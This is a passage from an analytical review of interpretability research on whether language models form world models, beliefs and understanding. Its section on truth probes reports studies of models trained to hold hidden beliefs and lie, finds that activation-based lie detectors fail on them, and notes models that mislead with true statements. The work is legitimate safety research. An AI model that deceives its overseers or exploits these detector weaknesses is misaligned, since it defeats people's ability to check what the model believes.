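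The network also doesn't always need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, it often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where their probes could read the full board. By then fewer squares are empty and a larger share of those are legal moves, so a shortcut may often be enough. Yet editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed the predicted moves as expected, so the network seems to have more than one way to find legal moves.

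### The same game in seven models

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, every model made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time. Prior training on ordinary text gave no consistent advantage and often made the models worse at the game. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

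Yuan and Søgaard also tested whether different models represent the game in similar ways. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's and measured the cosine similarity between the mapped activations and the second model's actual activations. The average similarity was between 0.73 and 0.97 when they fitted the map without using information about which activations came from the same position. They regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

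That conclusion doesn't follow. The models in this comparison were trained on only 20,000 games, and the ones trained on random games still predicted illegal moves between 24% and 38% of the time. Two models can resemble each other because both track how many moves have been played, or because they make the same mistakes. Yuan and Søgaard also present the result as a counterexample to the claim that systems trained only on text cannot solve the grounding problem, but a match between two models relates their representations only to each other. The replication is good evidence that many architectures can learn the legal moves, but the evidence that a network uses an internal representation of the board still comes mainly from the interventions on Othello-GPT.

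### Tests of coherence

A network can nearly always predict a legal next move and still have a faulty picture of the game, because many different boards allow the same moves. Vafa, Chen and colleagues therefore developed stricter tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), based on a fact about systems with a finite number of states. If two sequences lead to the same state, exactly the same continuations must be possible after both. If they lead to states that differ in what can follow, some continuation must be possible after one and not the other.

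For example, two taxi routes may end at the same junction. A model with a coherent map should accept the same onward routes after both. A model trained on random walks through the streets scored 100% when the test considered only the next turn, but 50% when it also considered longer continuations. Testing only the next turn would have missed this inconsistency.

They applied the same tests to Li and colleagues' two Othello networks. The one trained on random games passed, but the one trained on championship games did not. In a further test, they replaced some of each network's moves with other legal moves. The network trained on random games still produced nearly perfect games, while the other failed immediately.

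Both networks had the same architecture and objective, so their training data must explain the difference. The cause could be the number of games, since the random set was more than a hundred times larger. It could also be the kind of game, since experts avoid most legal moves and a network trained on their games seldom sees what happens after a bad one. The probes agree with the behavioural tests here, as Li and colleagues had already found a similar gap with them, with an error rate of at least 9.4% on the championship network.

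### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network relies on its supposed world model when it learns something new. In other words, they asked whether its inductive biases favour solutions based on that model. Despite its name, the *inductive bias probe* does not read activations. For Othello, it works as follows:

1. Give every board a label of 0 or 1 at random, so that two lists of moves leading to the same board always have the same label.
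2. Train a copy of the network further on 100 labelled lists.
3. Record which labels this copy gives to lists that it has not seen.
4. Repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, starting from the original network each time.
5. Compare the answers for pairs of lists.

The comparison gives two scores. If φ(x) is the board after the list of moves x, and m(x) is the label that a copy predicts, then before rescaling they are

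R = P(m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′))

D = P(m(x) ≠ m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

R measures whether the network treats lists alike when they lead to the same board, and D measures whether it distinguishes lists that lead to different boards. Both are necessary, because a network that gave every list the same label would score perfectly on R and zero on D. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

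A transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for R and 0.62 for D. One that started the test with random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on Othello did not improve either score. The trained network was also more likely to confuse two boards if they had the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues suggest that such networks generalise from the set of legal moves instead of the board itself.

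This is stronger evidence against the claim that the network treats the board as the natural basis for any new task than against the claim that it represents the board, because the same activations can carry other information. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT also represents which discs have just changed colour, and these can differ between two move lists that end in the same position. A copy that relied on this information could give those lists different labels even if it represented the board perfectly. The test also covered only openings of at most ten moves.

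Vafa and colleagues' other results on Othello are more favourable to the trained transformer. When they trained it further to judge which colour had more discs, it reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for a transformer that started from random weights. The trained transformer had evidently learned something useful about the board from predicting moves.

They also report that networks with better scores on the inductive bias probe do better on new tasks of this kind, but they give the correlations without a sign. Recalculating them from the published tables gives the same sizes, but with a negative sign in all three tasks. This is largely because an untrained recurrent network has by far the best combination of R and D but does poorly on the tasks. These correlations therefore don't show that a high score predicts success on new tasks.

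### Kepler without Newton

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation:

F = G m₁m₂ / r².

The force F between a planet and the sun depends on their masses, m₁ and m₂, and falls with the square of the distance r between them. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns something like Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999).

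They then trained the network further to predict forces and used a search program to find a simple formula that fitted its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they applied the same procedure to a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

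A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so the network couldn't have learned the mass from the positions alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by giving the network two true force values from each test orbit. The strange formulas came from a search program that fitted the network's predictions, and such a program will return some formula even if the predictions are erratic. Nobody found the formulas inside the network. The experiment shows that the network did not generalise as Newton's law requires, but it doesn't show that the network computed with the cosine of a cosine.

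The network may also have had no need for forces, since one can predict an orbit by fitting an ellipse to it. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated this possibility and found three design choices that affect what a transformer learns about orbits:

- *Coordinates.* The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate token, so nothing told it that neighbouring intervals were close together. After training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the token vectors only roughly (R² of about 0.86). Liu and colleagues used continuous numbers instead.
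- *Noise.* With continuous numbers, small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to the positions during training made the network much better at recovering from its own errors.
- *Memory.* Newton's law determines the next position from the current position and velocity, which one can estimate from the last two positions. Liu and colleagues therefore varied how many past positions the network could use.

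The number of past positions had a striking effect. The figures below are the best R² that linear probes reached in any layer:

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian network made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. So a network can predict well without representing forces, and an objective that rewards only prediction may favour a network that doesn't represent them.

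The study gives a plausible reason for the original failure, but it doesn't show that the network with two positions uses Newton's law. Its evidence comes from linear probes, without interventions. The sun had the same gravitational strength in every simulation, so the force depended only on the planet's current position. The input therefore already contained the information about the force, and the probes show only that the network made it easier to extract. Liu and colleagues also didn't repeat the inductive bias probe on their networks, so nobody has shown that these changes would improve the result on that probe.

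### What a world model has to do

People who disagree about these results often mean different things by "world model". The weakest claim, which I'll call *used correspondence*, is that some internal states correspond to features of the domain and that the network uses those states. *Global coherence* requires the network to treat sequences consistently according to the state they lead to, even in unusual situations. *Support for planning* requires it to choose between possible actions by working out their consequences.

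| Claim | Main evidence for | Main evidence against or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Used correspondence | Interventions on Othello-GPT | Liu and colleagues' orbital networks have only probe results |
| Global coherence | The network trained on random Othello games passes the 2024 tests | The championship and street-map networks fail; trained networks do poorly on the inductive bias probe |
| Support for planning | None of these experiments tests it directly | Errors increase when models produce two Othello moves in a row |

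Othello-GPT meets the information and use conditions about as clearly as any network discussed so far. Its training also gives a good reason to say that its states can be wrong, because tracking the actual board helps it predict legal moves. If its state for a square indicates "mine" when the disc is the opponent's, the network misrepresents the board.

The claims can't be ranked so that each one implies those below it. Blockhead could pass any coherence test short enough for its table without having an internal state that corresponds to the board. A network could represent most of a board and use that representation, yet fail a coherence test because a few of its local rules conflict. Similarly, Yetman's driver could plan a good route with a map that is right only about the highways. Global coherence is therefore too strict a requirement for representation, although it matters a great deal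 to anyone who wants to rely on the model in unfamiliar situations.

Planning requires more than an accurate world model. Othello-GPT's training on random games never rewarded it for choosing strong moves, so the training did not encourage it to compare the consequences of different moves. A model can also produce two legal moves in a row without planning, since neither move has to serve a goal.

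### From board games to ordinary text

Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the general claim that a network trained only to predict the next token can't represent the process that produced the tokens. The network's small size doesn't weaken the counterexample, but the result doesn't show that a model trained on ordinary text represents the world people write about.

Othello offers unusually good conditions for forming a world model. The moves determine the board completely, every training game obeys the same rules, and the random games cover an enormous variety of positions. Text depends partly on its writers' purposes and mistakes. In that respect it is more like the championship games, which reflect the players' purposes. The network trained on those games failed the coherence tests, but large language models learn from far more data than that network, so the comparison doesn't show that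 they would fail too.

The failures are equally hard to generalise. The orbital network read positions as thousands of initially unrelated tokens, and its training contained no explanation of gravity, whereas a large language model is trained on physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three leading models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the gravitational force, without naming the quantity, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor. This suggests that the models didn't recognise the quantity from the numbers, but it is little evidence about whether they could apply Newton's law when asked, and none about the stronger models released since.

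Direct evidence from text models is less complete. Probes can read places and dates from their activations, though word associations can explain much of that success. A 2021 study cited by Li and colleagues found at least weak traces of the state of a described situation in language models trained further on artificial stories. A test as strong as the one on Othello-GPT could use Barenholtz's example of a café that moves from Dallas to Paris. Researchers would find an internal state that tracks the café's location, then change it. They would check whether the model's answers about the local language, the currency and the time difference with New York changed while its answer about the owner's name stayed the same.

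## Belief and understanding: what must be added to a representation

If a language model passed the test about the café, that would be good evidence that one of its internal states represents the café as being in Dallas. It wouldn't show that the model *believes* this, because the same state might occur while the model continues a short story or works out what a badly informed customer would say. Belief is an attitude towards a proposition, which is something that can be true or false, and a system can have other attitudes towards the same proposition. Williams and colleagues point out that believing a house is on fire is quite different from intending to set it on fire.

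Understanding requires something that belief does not. Someone who reads in a guidebook that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain may believe it without knowing why altitude affects the boiling point.

### Probes for truth

If a model has beliefs, some internal state may mark statements as true or false. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell looked for such a state. They collected about 6,000 statements on six topics, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat", and trained probes, which were small neural networks, to predict from a model's activations which statements were true. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't succeed by learning patterns specific to its training topics. The probes did well, and the paper's title claims that a model's internal state "knows when it's lying".

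Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for a Llama model with 33 billion parameters and tested them on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the probes' accuracy on scientific facts, where guessing would give about 50%. For the last column, they trained new probes on all the original topics and on negated sentences about companies.

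| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 83% | 41% | 53% |
| Fourth from last | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| Eighth from last | 81% | 37% | 60% |

They ran the same test on sentences about companies, and across both topics five of the six results on negations were worse than chance before the extra training. A score below 50% is more revealing than one at 50%. A probe that is right about only one of a sentence and its negation has given both the same label. If the negated sentences were typical of the rest, a fall from 82% to 37% means that at least 45% of them got the same label as the original sentence. The probes may have responded to whether "earth" and "orbits the sun" belong together, which the word "not" doesn't change.

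Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search. It uses pairs consisting of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻. The probe gives each a number p between 0 and 1, and training minimises

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term penalises the probe if the two numbers don't add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second penalises it for giving both a probability near 0.5. For example, a probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that always outputs 0.5 for both has a loss of 0.25.

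Burns and colleagues often reached accuracies above 80%. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple sentences and their negations, the loss was close to zero but accuracy was only 50–57%, and 50% is the lowest score the method allows. At one layer, the probe's outputs averaged 0.99 for sentences without a negation and 0.01 for sentences with one. It had learned to detect the word "not", which satisfies both terms of the loss perfectly. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by normalising the activations of the two groups separately, but this didn't help here.

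Better data might fix both methods, but Levinstein and Herrmann also raise a problem that more data won't easily solve. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and nearly all of these are also commonly believed, easy to check online and acceptable to say. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" would do just as well on them as one that detected truth. Dropping the labels doesn't help, because the probabilities that a statement is and isn't "true and commonly believed" also add up to 1. Suppose a probe classifies "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" as true. Its output would be the same whether the model has a false belief or the probe has found a state that tracks popular opinion.

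### The search for a general truth direction

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark responded to this criticism by building new datasets and intervening on the directions they found with probes. Their results were mixed, as the direction that separated true from false statements about cities seemed to change when the statements were negated. *Truth is Universal* describes a later classifier designed to handle such differences. It distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy.

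*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same 94% accuracy for a classifier that reads layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, and concludes that the model's early to middle layers determine whether a statement is true. If so, the model gives some wrong answers even though it can tell what is right. But the classifier's accuracy doesn't show that the model itself ever treats a claim as true.

The most demanding recent test, Cooney's *Did you lie?* (2026), gave less encouraging results. It compared two kinds of lying. In the first, a prompt gives a model a reason to lie. In the second, training has given the model a hidden belief that contradicts what it says. Cooney trained 13 models to lie in the second way and checked for the hidden belief in their written reasoning and in their behaviour on new tasks. On prompted lies, across 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters,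 all four lie detectors tested worked better on more capable models. On the specially trained models, two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities, three of the four detectors, did much worse.

Only a detector that read the models' written reasoning still did well, with an average accuracy of 82% when lies and honest answers counted equally. It did well partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in that reasoning. The other detectors may have relied on signs that a model had been told to lie, which would be missing when a model lies without being told to. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

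These experiments also need an independent way to establish what a model believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses a *default belief*, a stance that the model's helpful assistant persona states consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The experimenters ask the assistant each question five times, discard the questions it gets wrong, and test whether probes can still recover the default belief when the model plays a character who says the opposite. This setup is sensible, but it assumes that the assistant's statements express the model's beliefs and the character's do not. Because the experimenters discard the questions the assistant gets wrong, the test also can't show whether a probe would detect a false belief.

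Even a perfect truth probe wouldn't detect every deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably mislead people with statements that aren't false.

### Four conditions for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions, each a matter of degree, that an internal state should meet before we call it belief-like.

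| Condition | What it requires | A test | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The beliefs we read off are mostly true where the model should know the answer | Compare them with settled facts | The probes that got only 37% of negated facts right |
| Coherence | They are consistent, extend to combinations of sentences and survive rephrasing | Compare "The cup is to the right of the dog" with "The dog is to the left of the cup" | A sentence and its negation both count as true |
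| Uniformity | The same way of reading them works for every subject | Train a probe on cities and test it on plants | The truth direction for cities changes with negative wording |
| Use | The model relies on them, as beliefs, to produce its output | Change the state and see whether the model's advice gets worse | A forecaster succeeds by reversing his uncle's bad stock tips, but the uncle still trades on the tips |

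The uncle example shows why accuracy isn't enough for belief. Forecasts based entirely on what he says are usually right, but they aren't his beliefs, because he acts as if the opposite were true. A probe could similarly turn a model's activations into accurate verdicts that play no part in what the model does.

Herrmann and Levinstein defend requiring accuracy, even though people can have false beliefs, by comparing the problem to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. We would start with the speaker's beliefs about simple things, such as whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room, and assume that these are mostly true. We would leave topics such as monetary policy for later. They concede that a model trained on carefully chosen falsehoods could have reasonable beliefs that are nearly all false. But it is much harder to test whether a belief is reasonable than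 whether it is true, and true beliefs are what would explain a model's success.

Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model that believed both, or disbelieved both, would be incoherent. Coherence is too weak a condition by itself, as the probe that learned to detect "not" shows.

Uniformity is the most questionable of the four conditions on belief, though it matters a great deal for measuring beliefs. If neuroscientists discovered that people store geography and arithmetic in completely different ways, we wouldn't conclude that people lack beliefs about one of them. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement and accept that a model which tracked truth differently in different domains would have beliefs in *some* sense. But without uniformity, a probe trained on questions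 we can answer gives us little evidence of what a model believes about questions we can't, and those are the beliefs we would most like to know.

The use condition is harder to test for belief than for grammar. If we change a subject from singular to plural, we know which verb form to expect. But the effect of a belief depends on what else a system believes and what it is trying to do. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. If we shift its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it recommends the newspaper, we have evidence that it was using the belief. A model trying to get the user wet would have recommended something other than the umbrella from the start, but a false belief about umbrellas would make it worse at its task too.

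Marks and Tegmark tested a simpler use by asking a model whether statements were true or false and changing the state that seemed to encode the answer. A belief should affect more than true-or-false judgements. Gurnee and colleagues came closer to showing such wider effects when they swapped "France" for "China" and changed the answers to several different questions, although they were studying concepts, not beliefs.

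Herrmann and Levinstein regard Harding's misrepresentation criterion as redundant for belief, because a state that marks statements as true or false can already mark one wrongly.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four conditions to language models. They found that large models did well on accuracy and that steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Coherence was moderate. Uniformity depended on the probe's training data, since only varied data gave a direction that worked across subjects. Mendozza and Søgaard take this to support the claim that models can have beliefs, at least on undemanding theories that identify belief with its causal role. Their results are compatible with Cooney's, because a direction can work well across many subjects and still fail to reveal a belief that a model has been trained to hide.

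### Degrees of belief

Philosophers call a person's degree of confidence in a claim a *credence*. Economists can measure credences by paying for accurate forecasts. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability x of rain and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. A forecaster whose credence is 70% maximises their expected payment by announcing 70%. Language models can't spend money and may not want it, so this method doesn't work on them.

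Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street have examined three other ways to measure a model's credences, and Millière and Buckner report their objection to each:

- *Ask the model how confident it is.* The model generates its answer partly at random, so the number it states may depend on chance.
- *Ask the same question many times and count the answers.* The count depends on settings that the user controls.
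- *Use the probabilities that the model assigns to words.* These are probabilities of tokens, and a credence is confidence in a proposition.

The second method has a temperature setting, T, which controls how random the output is. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 80% and "Sydney" 20% as the capital of Australia. At a temperature of 1, it will answer "Canberra" about 80% of the time. At 0.5 the figure is 94%, and at 2 it is 67%. The model's activations before it answers are the same in all three cases, so they contain no difference that could count as a change in confidence.

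We could decide to use the probabilities at a temperature of 1, but the third objection would remain. A model might give "Sydney" 20% because it is unsure, or because it is sure that the capital is Canberra and expects one writer in five to get it wrong. It might also split its confidence in a single proposition among several wordings.

Truth probes have the same problem. In contrast-consistent search, a probe that assigns 0.6 to a statement and 0.4 to its negation can reduce its loss by moving to 0.99 and 0.01, however uncertain the model is. Keeling and Street's objections are most persuasive against precise numbers. Changing the temperature never changes which of the two cities is more probable, so a ranking that also stayed the same when the wording changed would be better evidence of confidence than any single percentage.

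### What would count as evidence of belief?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein hold that having a mind requires both internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet five conditions taken from different theories of representation. The models' internal states carry information about the world, cause behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent and owe their role to selection in training. Beliefs and desires must also work together to produce actions, so Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by its pursuing goals. Models' behaviour in games suggests that they may be, but models' answers can change with the wording of a prompt, and Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open. The case that a model pursues goals would be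 stronger if it pursued the same goal under many wordings and changed its plan when it learned something new.

David Chalmers recommends looking for *generalised* propositional attitudes, which resemble human beliefs and desires but lack some of their properties. He calls this programme propositional interpretability. A model might, for instance, have a state that guides its answers as a belief would but disappears when the conversation ends. We could usefully describe that state without settling whether it is a belief.

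Chalmers needs more specific evidence than a list of the concepts active in a model. "Paris", "capital" and "France" could all be active whether a model is considering, asserting or denying that Paris is the capital of France. Researchers would have to find out how the model combines these concepts into a proposition, and what distinguishes accepting the proposition from merely considering it. Williams and colleagues describe both questions as open.

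Interpretationists hold that we have good reason to ascribe beliefs to a system if doing so best explains its behaviour, whether or not anyone has looked inside it. Cappelen and Dever defend a strong version of this view when they argue that ChatGPT has a mind. Interpretationists can also explain role-play. If a model says that the earth is flat only when someone asks it to play a flat-earther, the best explanation of everything it says is that it believes the earth is round and is playing a part.

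Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that one can explain any behaviour by ascribing sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences. If a model recommends a newspaper over an umbrella in the rain, it may believe that newspapers keep people drier, or it may know that umbrellas work better and want the user to get wet. We need a standard for what a rational agent would believe in the circumstances to choose between such explanations, although neither people nor models fully meet it.

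Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that a language model's behaviour could be enough, because it is almost entirely text. This is less of an obstacle when developers turn a model into an agent by giving it tools and memory, because its actions can then support or contradict what it says. Blockhead remains a problem for interpretationists in general, as it is for Cappelen and Dever, because ascribing beliefs to it would explain its conversation very well.

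### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that one kind of understanding consists in "seeing connections". They distinguish three tiers of understanding according to what a model connects.

*Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of the same thing. The main example is a feature that Adly Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder. It responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, to descriptions that didn't name the bridge and to photographs of it, and its strongest activations occurred only when the bridge was present. When the researchers amplified the feature, Claude kept bringing conversations back to the bridge, and even named it when asked which food at McDonald's has the most calories.

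Sparse autoencoders also find features in random networks, but most of those features respond to only a few tokens, so this finding doesn't explain a feature that responds to photographs and to text in several languages. Amplifying that feature gives weaker evidence, as steering usually does, because it doesn't show how the model ordinarily uses the feature.

*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, such as Michael Jordan being a basketball player, and tracks facts that change. Othello-GPT's internal board is a clear example of such tracking, because it changes with every move and guides the next one. Recalling a fact is weaker evidence of this understanding, since a model could link "Michael Jordan" to "basketball" without connecting either to anything else.

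*Principled understanding* connects many facts through a rule. Beckmann and Queloz's example is grokking, such as when the network trained on modular addition replaced its memorised answers with a method based on rotation.

This account explains why representing something isn't enough for understanding it. A network could represent every number and still look up each sum separately. However, the lowest tier of understanding requires very little. In related work, Beckmann suggests that a system may only need to distinguish its inputs in ways that help it produce the right outputs, including in new cases. By that standard, a network that correctly sorts new photographs of cats and dogs would have some understanding of cats. Beckmann and Queloz might accept this, but anyone who thinks understanding cats includes knowing facts about them, such as what they eat, would not.

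### Several mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz think that these forms of understanding remain very different from ours, because a model often runs several dissimilar mechanisms in parallel. For example, Claude uses two pathways to add 36 and 59, and the variable-binding network kept a shortcut alongside its general mechanism.

A model may answer one addition problem by a general procedure and the next from a memorised association, so it is misleading to ask whether the model understands addition as if a single mechanism produced all its answers. Finding a mechanism is also weaker evidence of understanding, because other pathways may override it, as world knowledge did in the experiments on syllogisms.

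People combine methods too. Someone adding 36 and 59 may notice that 59 is nearly 60, and most adults recall 7 × 8 without calculating it. But people can usually compare the results, notice a conflict and decide which method to trust. If a model's pathways only add their contributions to the output, the most influential pathway determines the answer even when it is wrong. A model that could detect such conflicts and rely on the better method would be closer to human understanding, even if its individual mechanisms were unfamiliar.

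### Disagreements that more data won't resolve

Imagine two models whose workings researchers know completely. The first has an internal state that meets all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for factual statements, but its apparent goals change with the wording of each request. The second gives consistent answers and carries out sensible plans over thousands of conversations, but it tracks truth through a set of unrelated states, and no probe works for more than one subject.

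Herrmann and Levinstein would find it more useful to ascribe beliefs to the first model. An interpretationist would rather ascribe them to the second, because beliefs and goals explain so much of what it does. Goldstein and Levinstein would say that the first model represents the world but lacks stable dispositions to act. They could say that the second has beliefs if its many separate states still count as representations. Chalmers could describe the attitudes of both models and leave open how much they resemble human beliefs. None of these verdicts depends on a mistake about the models, so no further probe or intervention would settle the disagreement.

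People's reasons for asking whether a model has beliefs may help them choose what to require of a belief. An auditor checking models for lies needs states that a probe can read across many subjects, and so has a reason to require uniformity. Someone who wants to know whether a model can be harmed may care more about whether it has desires that can be frustrated, which a truth probe does little to show. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention that models may differ so much from familiar minds that our existing concepts have no determinate application to them. We would then have to decide how to extend those concepts.

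People can also agree about how a network works and disagree about whether it understands. The philosopher Paul Boghossian holds that a person makes an inference only if they *take* their premises to support their conclusion. Someone who thinks that understanding requires this could accept every detail of how the network adds by rotation and still deny that it understands addition, because nothing in the network takes one number to be a reason for another. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network has learned the principle that connects the sums, which is what they mean by understanding.
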